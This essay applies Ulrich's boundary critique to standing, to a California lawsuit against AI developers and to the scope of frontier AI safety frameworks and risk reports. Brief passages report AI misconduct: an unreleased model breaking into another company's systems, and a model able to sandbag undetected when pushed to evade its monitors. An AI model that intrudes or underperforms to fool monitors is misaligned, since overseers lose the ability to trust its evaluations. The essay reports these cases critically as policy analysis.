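Ulrich says experience shows that such a challenge works, but he doesn't describe a case in which it did. There may have been many, since people often ask awkward questions at public meetings and hardly anyone writes up the results. Failed attempts are even less likely to be recorded, so a collection of success stories wouldn't show how often such challenges work.

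A proper test would not be very difficult to arrange. Researchers could find residents affected by a real plan and spend an hour teaching half of them to ask boundary questions, while the others spend an hour reading about the plan. Each group would then question an expert whose employer wants the plan approved. The researchers would record whether the expert justified his boundaries, limited his claim or avoided the question. They would also ask the audience before and after the meeting who they thought would benefit from the plan.

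The challenge could fail in such a test for two reasons. If the trained residents couldn't find a boundary judgment, or kept getting drawn into technical arguments, Ulrich would be wrong about what ordinary people can do. But if they asked good questions and the audience didn't mind when the expert dismissed those questions, he could be right about their ability but wrong about how much it helps them.

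## What kind of standing the argument gives

An expert who dismisses a good question may be reasoning badly, treating someone badly, breaking the law, or excluding a person from a decision that is partly hers. Each of these complaints depends on a different kind of standing, or entitlement to have an objection heard and answered. The table compares them using the example of a provincial government's plan to build a dam that would harm the villages downstream.

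| Kind of standing | What it entitles someone to | Example | What Ulrich's argument needs in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A judgment of her objection on its merits | A student abroad who reads the engineer's report and notices that the villages are missing | Nothing |
| Moral | An answer | A baby in one of the villages | Planners owe reasons to the people who bear a plan's consequences |
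| Legal | A hearing in court | A rival builder who says the government broke its own tendering rules | A law that lets people in his position sue |
| Decision-making | A vote, or some other share in the decision | A voter in the provincial capital who has never heard of the villages | A rule about who decides |

If Ulrich's argument succeeds, it establishes epistemic standing but none of the other kinds in the table. The premises in the last column may all be true, but they don't follow from the nature of boundary judgments.

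### Objections that anyone can raise

The student's question is as strong as a villager's, because its strength comes from what the report left out. A villager who has fished in the river all her life is more likely to think of the question, but that doesn't make it any stronger.

The philosopher Christopher Hookway described in 2010 how a person can deny someone this kind of standing without being rude. He imagined a teacher who answers a pupil's requests for information but never treats her questions as contributions to the discussion, and he thought this wronged her as an inquirer. An engineer does much the same if someone asks him "Did you count the villages?" and he explains how much water the reservoir will hold.

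However, the entitlement is modest. If the engineer did count the villages on page 40, he can settle the matter by saying so. If 300 people write to him, he can sort their letters into a dozen distinct objections and answer those.

### When planners owe an answer

A villager may feel that the engineer owes her more than he owes the student. The engineer could accept that his conclusion has lost its support, credit her for noticing, and add that he answers only to his client. This would be callous but not illogical. To show that he has wronged her, she needs the premise that planners owe reasons to the people who bear the consequences of their plans.

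Ulrich passes over this step quickly. In the 2022 discussion he writes that people come to sense that justifying a boundary is less a question of expertise than "one of concern and responsibility". His argument supports the part about expertise, but the part about responsibility is a moral view, though one that many people share. Ulrich needs only the idea that people who impose losses on others should be prepared to say why. He can't use Habermas's stronger version, that a norm needs the agreement of everyone it might affect, because he has given up trying to validate claims through discussion.

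An engineer can fulfill the duty to answer even if the villager dislikes the answer. A reply such as "We counted your fishing and decided that the electricity was worth more" gives her something definite to dispute. The engineer can also publish one good reply for everyone with the same objection, which makes the duty manageable even when a plan affects millions of people.

Being affected by a decision isn't always enough to create such a duty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her decision greatly affects all four, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. She arguably doesn't owe the men she turns down her reasons either, because the choice is hers.

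One could therefore limit the duty to people whose rights are at stake. When a reader called Bill described Ulrich's method as relying on "those whose rights are affected", Ulrich told him he was quite right. This limit excludes the suitors, who have no right to be chosen. It also excludes a novelist who loses readers to chatbots, much as a baker loses customers to a new bakery, but includes a patient whose medical records an AI agent leaks. However, it makes the villager's case depend on whether she has a right to the fish. If her family has fished there for generations without any legal title, she and the engineer may disagree about whether she has that right, and boundary questions won't settle the disagreement.

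### Who counts as affected

People affected by a plan ask for more when they demand a share in the decision than when they demand an answer. The usual justification for giving them a share is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. An old version of the idea is the Roman law maxim that what touches all should be approved by all.

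The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the all-affected principle in his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, as a possible way to decide who should belong to a democratic electorate. People can't settle this by voting, since they would first need to know who may vote on it. Goodin found a difficulty in using the principle instead, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are.

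This can be awkward. Suppose the government will dam either the north river or the south river, and the villagers on each river want the dam on the other one. If only the villagers on one river vote, they will choose the other river, and the dam will affect people who had no vote.

The obvious remedy is to let both groups vote, because the decision could affect either. Goodin adopts this remedy by replacing "affected" with "possibly affected". But the government could also build a coal plant, which would affect people downwind of it, or buy electricity from abroad, or do something that nobody has suggested yet. If everyone whom any possible option might affect should have a vote, Goodin thinks the principle implies that virtually everybody in the world should have a vote on virtually everything. Since this is hardly practical, he also considers substitutes, such as limiting what a state may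 do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

In Ulrich's terms, who belongs to the electorate is itself a boundary judgment. This is a serious problem for him because he wants legitimate democratic processes to choose between rival boundaries. A villager who asks why the engineer left her out may be told that the voters will decide, and then find that she isn't one of them. She can challenge that boundary too, but even if her challenge is sound, there may be no other electorate to decide it.

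Goodin's difficulty is less of a problem for the claim that planners owe people an answer. The government has to know who the voters are before they vote, but it can explain itself to the southern villagers after it has chosen their river. An explanation is worth much less once the builders have finished. However, the government can also publish its reasons for each option before it chooses, without knowing which villagers will need them.

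### Speaking for those who cannot speak

The baby can't object, follow an explanation or vote. For such cases, Ulrich's checklist includes the question of who is, and who ought to be, the "witness" to the interests of people who are affected but not involved. In 2022, Ulrich divided this into two questions, whom the planners treat as a legitimate stakeholder and who argues the case of those who cannot speak for themselves. The first question is about membership, so it raises Goodin's problem again, because somebody has to decide that people born in 2060, or the fish, count before anyone can speak for them.

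The other is about representation. A future generation can't dismiss a witness who misrepresents it, as voters can dismiss a politician. Witnesses can also contradict each other. One might argue that people in 2060 will want clean electricity and another that they will want a living river, and neither can ask them. "Witness" is a sensible word for the role, because a witness gives evidence and leaves the decision to others. She has the same epistemic standing as the student and speaks for people with a moral claim, but it doesn't follow that she should have their votes.

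Whether a witness may go to court depends on the law. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the United States Supreme Court ruled that an environmental group couldn't sue to stop a ski resort in a Californian valley, because the group hadn't claimed that the resort would affect the group itself or its members. By contrast, in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to speak for it, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. This in effect answered both of Ulrich's questions, since the river now counts and the law sets out who speaks for it, though the two spokespeople can still be wrong about what the river needs.

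### When nobody has to listen

Someone with epistemic and moral standing may still be powerless. Flood and Jackson asked why planners should bother with the people they affect, and Michael Jackson had been making a broader form of this objection since his 1985 review of Ulrich's book. He considers Ulrich's approach critical in Kant's sense, which means examining the presuppositions of a claim, but not in the sense of Marx or Habermas. A critic in Marx's sense also asks how a society's economic and political arrangements lead people to hold those presuppositions, and who profits when they do.

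The valley's landowners show what Jackson thinks is missing. They may own the tenants' houses, sit on the council and employ the engineer's brother. The tenant can expose a boundary judgment in the engineer's report without changing any of this. She may also have grown up believing that people like her shouldn't contradict engineers, and she won't learn where that belief came from by asking a list of questions about the dam.

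Jackson also sorted systems methods by the situations they suit. In some situations people share a goal, in others they disagree but can compromise, and in "coercive" ones the powerful impose their will. He assigned Ulrich's method to the coercive type, but only to simple cases where everyone can see who holds the power. He thought it much less useful when power is hidden in an organisation's structure or culture.

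Gerald Midgley, another British systems researcher, doubted that Ulrich's method suits coercive situations at all. In *Dealing with coercion* (1997), he argues that coercion usually involves closing down debate. Ulrich's method works through debate, so people can use it when planners have to justify themselves in some forum. If the planners refuse to talk, Midgley thinks the people affected must first take political action, such as a campaign or direct action. This may eventually force the planners to reopen the discussion, and people could then ask boundary questions.

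Ulrich's main reply to this kind of criticism is *Beyond methodology choice* (2003), in which he rejects choosing methods to fit situations. He calls it a widespread misconception that "critical" and "emancipatory" methods are alternatives to the others, for use only in special situations. He argues that boundary critique is part of all critical inquiry, so people can't postpone it until someone has classified the situation. This seems right, since whoever calls a dispute "coercive" or "simple" has already decided who is party to it and whose silence matters.

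He also argues there that the emancipatory side of systems thinking comes from the requirements of discussion, not from a practitioner's "commitment". An engineer who offers reasons for a dam has entered a discussion in which other people may question those reasons, whether or not he likes it, so villagers don't have to depend on a sympathetic consultant. Ulrich adds that a good approach gives the public sphere its proper place, so the engineer's audience includes people outside the room.

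This is a better answer to Jackson's classification than to Midgley. The tenant can undercut an official's claim that the dam will benefit everyone, but if the official says only "The lorries arrive in June, so be out by May", there is no claim for her to undercut. Few organisations can only give orders, because they need permits, loans, customers or votes and must give reasons to get them. But they may give those reasons to a bank in another country, at a meeting the tenant never hears about.

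In the 2022 discussion, Ulrich considers organisations for which doing nothing is cheaper than acting responsibly. Gene, a reader, thinks in terms of authority, power and influence, while Ulrich says he is interested in the leverage that argument can produce by showing the public that a boundary is opportunistic. When an organisation says it knows of no damage, its customers think less of it once they realise that it chose where to look. This leverage still relies on argument, because people have a good reason for changing their minds about the organisation.

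Ulrich considers direct pressure second best, as his remarks on public shaming make clear. He hopes for a society in which democratic institutions control power and give people ways to resolve their conflicts, not for one without power. Even those who use pressure, he says, need "some sources of competence and of legitimation". This gives the argument a role that Jackson's objection doesn't address. A boycott would hurt the dam's builder just as much if it started from a false rumour, so the villagers need a sound objection to show that they are justified in starting one. But even a justified boycott may have no effect if the builder sells only to governments.

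### Going to court

The West Dulwich residents won in court because Lambeth Council, as a public authority, had a duty to consider their presentation and didn't. AI developers are private companies with no comparable general duty to consider what the public sends them, so people who want a judge to hear their objections need another legal ground.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer group Public Citizen. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day they were sued, and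 from letting AI systems run research into more capable ones.

The complaint emphasizes what the companies' leaders have said. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25 per cent risk that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs can use this estimate against Anthropic without calculating a risk themselves, just as Kant's believer needs only what her opponent cannot deny. But when they ask for a freeze, they go well beyond a polemical objection and make a claim of their own. Somebody could then ask whether they have considered the patients whom a more capable system might help.

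### What California requires of a plaintiff

The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general and certain local prosecutors can sue under it without having suffered any loss. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, everyone else can sue only if the practice has actually harmed them and caused them to lose money or property.

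Before 2004, California let anyone acting for the general public sue, even if the practice hadn't harmed them. That rule would have suited Ulrich's witness. Justice Evans (2023) explains in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* why it changed. Some people in law and business complained that lawyers were suing small businesses without a client or any evidence that someone had been harmed. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who had lost something themselves.

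The loss can be tiny, but it has to be economic. In an earlier case that Evans describes, customers had bought locks with an allegedly false "Made in U.S.A." label. The locks weren't defective, but the customers could sue because they wouldn't have bought them, or wouldn't have paid as much, if the label had been accurate. Fear and grief don't count under this law, however reasonable they are.

An organisation can't rely on its members' losses either, but the time of its own staff may be enough. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected to a policy by which the insurer Aetna discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that such costs can count as lost money or property if the organisation meets these conditions:

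- It had a genuine mission before the dispute, and the practice threatened that mission.
- It spent the resources in response to that threat.
- It did not spend them on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

This is probably the nonprofits' best route. EconoTimes reports that the Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with the risks of AI. The fund would have to show that this spending meets the conditions and resulted from the practices it complains about. Its standing would then depend on some staff time or office costs, although the complaint concerns products "that could kill us all" (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Under this law, a private plaintiff can't sue over a future danger to everyone unless it has already lost money or property.

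Whether people can sue therefore has little to do with how good their objections are. A teacher might notice that a developer tested its model's safety only in English, and ask an excellent question about her Portuguese-speaking pupils, without having lost any money. A customer who paid for a chatbot because of a false advertisement could sue even if he had never considered whom the developer's tests left out. The pensioner defrauded by a swindler who used a model did lose money, but she would still have to show that an unfair or unlawful practice by the developer caused her loss, and the swindler's involvement would make that harder.

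The medical association's case separates the two even more clearly. The association sued in July 2012. In July 2023, the state's Supreme Court ruled only that there was enough evidence for a trial on whether the association was entitled to sue. Justice Evans wrote that "we express no views" on whether Aetna's policy was a bad one.

The AI suit was at a much earlier stage in mid-November. Bot Mutiny found no ruling by the 13th, the day after the nonprofits filed, and none of the defendants had filed a response. Even if the plaintiffs are allowed to sue, they must show that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair. A boundary objection could help them here, because a California court can find a practice unfair even if no other law forbids it. They must then persuade the judge to order a freeze. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*,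 considers their evidence of danger much stronger than their case for this remedy. He notes that the complaint tends to equate developers' incomplete understanding of their models with an inability to control them, although people manage the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict everything about them.

A state government doesn't face the same obstacles. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked in September for an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing, until it had more safeguards in place. The judge hadn't ruled on the request. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, but an attorney general has far more power to get a company's attention than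 a villager with a good question.

California's rule about who may sue is also a boundary judgment, and voters adopted it through the kind of democratic process that Ulrich defers to. Anyone can ask whether a rule meant to protect small shops from opportunistic lawyers should also decide who may challenge the largest AI companies. The nonprofits could put that question to voters, but in court they have to satisfy the current rule.

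## Which scope choices in AI safety claims a non-expert can dispute

People can read an AI developer's safety documents and ask what they leave out without first having lost money. The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for, how bad a danger has to be before they act, and what they will do if a model reaches that level. They apply these frameworks to particular models in risk reports and in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. A non-expert can dispute a scope choice as the developer's equal when it concerns whether a harm matters, but usually not when it concerns whether the harm can occur.

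The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026, and that of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it still measured the model against the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

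The table takes one example of each kind of scope choice from these documents.

| Scope choice | A developer's answer | What a lay person could ask | Technical fact needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms | OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research | "Why isn't fraud on the list?" | How much the models help swindlers |
| Whose harms | Anthropic wants benefits to exceed costs for "the world at large" | "Will the people who bear the risk get the benefit?" | Who would suffer if something went wrong |
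| How severe | OpenAI counts thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Why not hundreds of people?" | None |
| Which uses | OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones | "Could a model do harm before you release it?" | What the model can reach during testing |
| What period | Anthropic reports on its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication | "Does this cover the model I'm using today?" | How much more capable any newer model is |
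| Who vouches for the result | Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision | "Who could have overruled them?" | None |

Most of these questions mix fact and value. Someone who asks about fraud may be saying that defrauded pensioners matter, which no engineer can refute, or that the models make fraud much easier, which somebody would have to investigate. Anthropic's phrase about the world at large has the same weakness as the dam engineer's total for the valley, since the world can gain overall while most people in it lose. Anthropic could say who it expects to lose, even if it answers that nobody can consult the whole world.

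The question about harm before release might have sounded far-fetched a few years ago, but a lay person could have asked it without foreseeing how the harm would happen. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

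### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, so it could in principle have withheld a model for being too persuasive.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion in the Preparedness Framework and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing AI-made content. It said it would address persuasion by investigating influence operations and through its other rules, which forbid customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Fortune reported that the changes to the framework as a whole divided safety experts, and that some praised its clearer categories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness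 Framework 2.0* that the company had downgraded or excluded key areas of risk.

That September, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding a "critical capability level" (a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards) for harmful manipulation. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments on manipulation. Researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a condition without AI or to one of two in which a model tried to steer them, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. The company still called the level "exploratory", but kept it in the April version of its framework.

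The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it follows the code, so manipulation is back in one of its documents, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but nobody outside the company can tell how manipulative a model would have to be for OpenAI to consider the risk unacceptable.

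It is worth asking whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about facts or about values. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. It refers to its definition of severe harm, but doesn't say which of the five persuasion fails. A lay person might therefore begin by asking "Which one?", because the answer determines how far she can argue:

- Plausible: a causal path must lead from the model's ability to severe harm. This is mostly a question of fact.
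- Measurable: tests must be able to track the danger. This is also a question of fact, and Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that researchers can measure at least some of it.
- Severe: the harm must reach the threshold in the table. Its likely size is a question of fact, but the threshold is a value judgment.
- Net new: people must have been unable to cause the harm in this way, or as cheaply or on such a scale, with the tools of about 2021. Historians of propaganda would have something to say about this.
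- Instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right. How quickly opinions shift is a question of fact, but whether slow harms deserve less attention is partly one of value.

Evidence on the factual questions has grown since OpenAI made its decision. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it hard to argue that persuasive ability is too weak or too vague to measure. It also suggests that AI offers something new, since anyone with a subscription might now have a better canvasser than anyone could previously hire.

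However, a donation to charity isn't a harm, and the study doesn't show that AI could swing an election. If a campaign run with AI did change who governed a country, perhaps nobody would die and no accountant could put the loss at hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm then wouldn't count as severe under OpenAI's definition, though many voters would consider it one of the worst things that could happen to their country. Experiments on persuasion can't settle that disagreement, and OpenAI's researchers have no more authority over it than the voters do.

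The two companies could therefore agree about every experiment and still treat manipulation differently. Some of the disagreement is factual, since they may disagree on whether tests before release predict how people will use a model afterwards. But the decision to count harm in deaths and dollars had already made it hard for persuasion to qualify, whatever the tests showed.

OpenAI says it reviews its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. It couldn't have considered the June study in April 2025, but a lay person can now ask whether the company has looked at persuasion again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of GPT-6 Astra listed the seven most important things to know about the launch, and persuasion was not among them. A summary has to leave things out, so the omission shows only that OpenAI ranked persuasion below other subjects,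 not that it ignored the subject.

### How many deaths make a harm severe

OpenAI has two thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework sets one at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower one, which covers any risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

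An attack that killed 400 people would meet one threshold but not the other. OpenAI explains that it designed one document to meet legal requirements and uses the other to manage what it considers the most serious risks. That explanation is reasonable, but it confirms that somebody chose each figure for a purpose rather than deriving it from biology or computer science. Other people can therefore ask whether the purpose is a good one.

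The thresholds also determine whose losses count. If AI helped swindlers take $5,000 each from ten million pensioners, the total would be

10,000,000 × $5,000 = $50 billion.

This is well short of hundreds of billions of dollars. It is far above $1 billion, but no single incident caused it, so it doesn't clearly meet the governance framework's test either. Measuring harm in dollars also gives more weight to the losses of richer people. If a million farming families each lost $800, perhaps a year's income, the total of $800 million would fall below the $1 billion threshold, while 500 owners of seaside villas losing $2.5 million each would exceed it, with a total of $1.25 billion.

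Anthropic gives no general figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it prefers this plain meaning to any statutory definition. For new biological and chemical weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as the Covid pandemic. Without a general figure, Anthropic doesn't have to defend an arbitrary number, but the boundary is also harder to dispute because a critic can't show that any particular disaster falls just outside it.

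OpenAI says it set its threshold for "severe" harm high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A reader can accept that reason and still object to the threshold. If a company has one team of specialists, it makes sense for them to work on pandemics before fraud. But a harm to 400 people can still be severe, and their families would be offended to be told it wasn't. "Highest priority" would be a more accurate name for the harms above OpenAI's threshold.

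### Why developers draw the line narrowly

A narrow claim is easier to test. Specialists can investigate whether a model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and publish a result that could be shown to be wrong, whereas nobody could design an experiment to show that a model is "safe". Ulrich should welcome narrow claims, since he wants people to say what their claims cover.

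Developers can also argue that a framework becomes less effective if it covers everything. A company that used the same procedure for rude answers and pandemics might give pandemics too little attention. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A shorter list also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when the company neglects a risk on it.

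The remaining argument is that the developer handles other harms elsewhere. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's framework leaves out the pensioner, but the company says its wider safety work covers many harms below the threshold, and its overview of GPT-6 Astra gives some evidence for this. OpenAI reports that the new model responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to help commit fraud, and that it applies suitable limits for users under 18 more consistently.

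Whether she should be satisfied depends on what the other policies can do. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" level of capability in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and the company promises to publish information about its tests in each category. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company usually enforces it after somebody has broken it. She could therefore ask, "If a model turned out to be very good at fraud, would you delay its release?" If OpenAI said yes, it would mostly not matter which document covers fraud. If it said no, it would have decided that the risk of fraud can never delay a release, which is a much bigger decision than which document should cover it.

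The requirement that a danger be measurable also deserves some suspicion. It justifies not announcing a meaningless test result, but it is a poor reason to stop watching a danger. OpenAI partly recognises this by keeping a second list of "research categories", such as models that replicate themselves, for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously or that don't meet its other criteria, but persuasion isn't on that list either.

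### Three questions about a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is a good document to question because the company states many of its boundaries. It covers three dangers: models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among its numbered claims, so readers can challenge its choice of threats as they can any other claim. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* for the technology site The Next Web.

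Suppose a teacher who uses Anthropic's model Claude for lesson plans reads about this rating. She might first ask, "Does this cover the model I'm using?" The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the company released Claude Opus 5 after that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The report alone is therefore not enough to support the statement "Claude poses a low risk" in September, though the rating of the July models is unaffected. Anthropic may have answered her question in another document, because its policy requires a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. The teacher would have to leave it to others to judge whether a new model is significantly more capable, since that is a technical question.

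She might then ask, "Low enough for whom?" A low risk can still be unacceptable. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that would kill ten million people is, on average, as bad as the certain death of 10,000. (These figures are invented, and the risk Anthropic rates as low may be much smaller.) The company's policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so Anthropic acknowledges that a "low" rating doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable. But its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The teacher gets help with lesson plans in return for her share of the risk, while her neighbour, who has never used a chatbot, may get very little.

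Anthropic can't go from "the risk is low" to "the risk is acceptable" without answering this question and explaining why people who gain nothing should bear the risk. The question doesn't show that the risk is higher than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic gives a serious reply in its policy, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. If that is true, the neighbour might be worse off without Anthropic. The teacher can reasonably ask for evidence for this prediction about competitors, but her objection about fairness doesn't refute it.

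Her last question might be, "Can anyone use the model without the safety filters?" Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to Constantin, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that until April 2026 the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out a would-be attacker.

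If someone had put this question to Anthropic in 2025, a correct answer would have disproved any claim that the filters covered all use of its models, but it would not have shown that anyone had learned how to make a weapon. Anthropic later had one of its models check every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model. A biology specialist would have to judge what the remaining 62 contained, and someone else would have to judge how many dangerous messages the checking model had missed.

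In 2025, though, the teacher might well have received a wrong answer given in good faith. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem. This looks like an error rather than a choice about what matters. Her question would have addressed the right issue, but finding the gap required someone with access to Anthropic's systems.

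### Where a lay challenge stops

Lay people can often ask a good technical question without being able to judge the answer. For any test of dangerous abilities, one such question is "How do you know the model was trying its best?" OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. It also tries to test versions that rarely refuse, with the best available tools. But a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. Astra was acting under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety rules. Judging how worrying this is requires expertise in such tests.

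Specialists with good access can disagree about the answers too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data to examine the company's account of AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The teacher has no way to tell who is right about the threshold.

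A non-expert can have a view on where to set the threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic's policy says progress meets this description if, among other conditions, it reaches double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Whether the threshold should be double or one and a half times that rate depends partly on how much warning people want before things change, and they need no training to have views on that. But deciding whether the rate has doubled requires agreement on how to measure progress, and deciding whether AI caused the change requires separating its contribution from that of extra staff and computers.

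Safeguards raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards to a matching standard. GPT-6 Astra reached that level. Anyone can ask where the standard is and whether OpenAI kept to its rule. The company can point to a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models, stricter isolation of the computers on which its models run, and monitoring of everything Astra does with tools. It is harder to tell whether these measures would stop a capable attacker. The details that would help a critic find out would also help the attacker, so a developer has good reason not to publish them.

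Some boundaries stay hidden for reasons like this, and others because nobody thinks to mention them. Anthropic promises to mark each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and tries to give a brief reason, so readers know that something is missing and can ask about it. Readers get no such hint when an omission is unmarked. For example, outsiders could only guess at the limits of OpenAI's monitoring until August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that the monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

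Her best option in such cases is to ask a broad question that calls for a definite answer, such as "Does your monitoring cover every model that can reach the internet?" The company may check if it doesn't know, and if it says yes, an employee, a regulator or a later report can show that the answer is false. The coal company's vague demand for "all possible ecological effects" had no such use because nobody could have answered it.

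### Who decides what the auditors check

Outside auditors could look at much that the teacher can't. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire some by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before the standards are settled. If nobody else decides what the auditors examine, the companies will decide it when they write the contracts.

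Recent outside reviews show how much the terms of a review matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" because they relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers said so. METR had better terms for its November review of the section on automated research. It saw far more data, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

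Anthropic has gone further than most in writing down how it chooses reviewers. Its policy excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the choice has also needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help hold it to its mission. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, and whether they disagree with its key claims. Nobody specifically asks them whether Anthropic chose the right harms. They may still say so if they think it didn't, because the policy only restricts them from revealing confidential information.

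OpenAI promises less. It will arrange outside tests of a model's abilities if it decides a release calls for them and suitable testers are available, and in its governance framework it says only that it "may" seek expert advice. An analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google DeepMind for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

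An audit of internal controls would help with some of these problems. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems might have found in a week that the filters weren't running on the contractors' platforms. But an auditor could check AI controls without questioning their scope, just as financial auditors check a cigarette company's accounts without asking whether it should sell cigarettes. She could confirm that OpenAI had run every test its framework requires and never consider persuasion, because the framework doesn't require tests for it.

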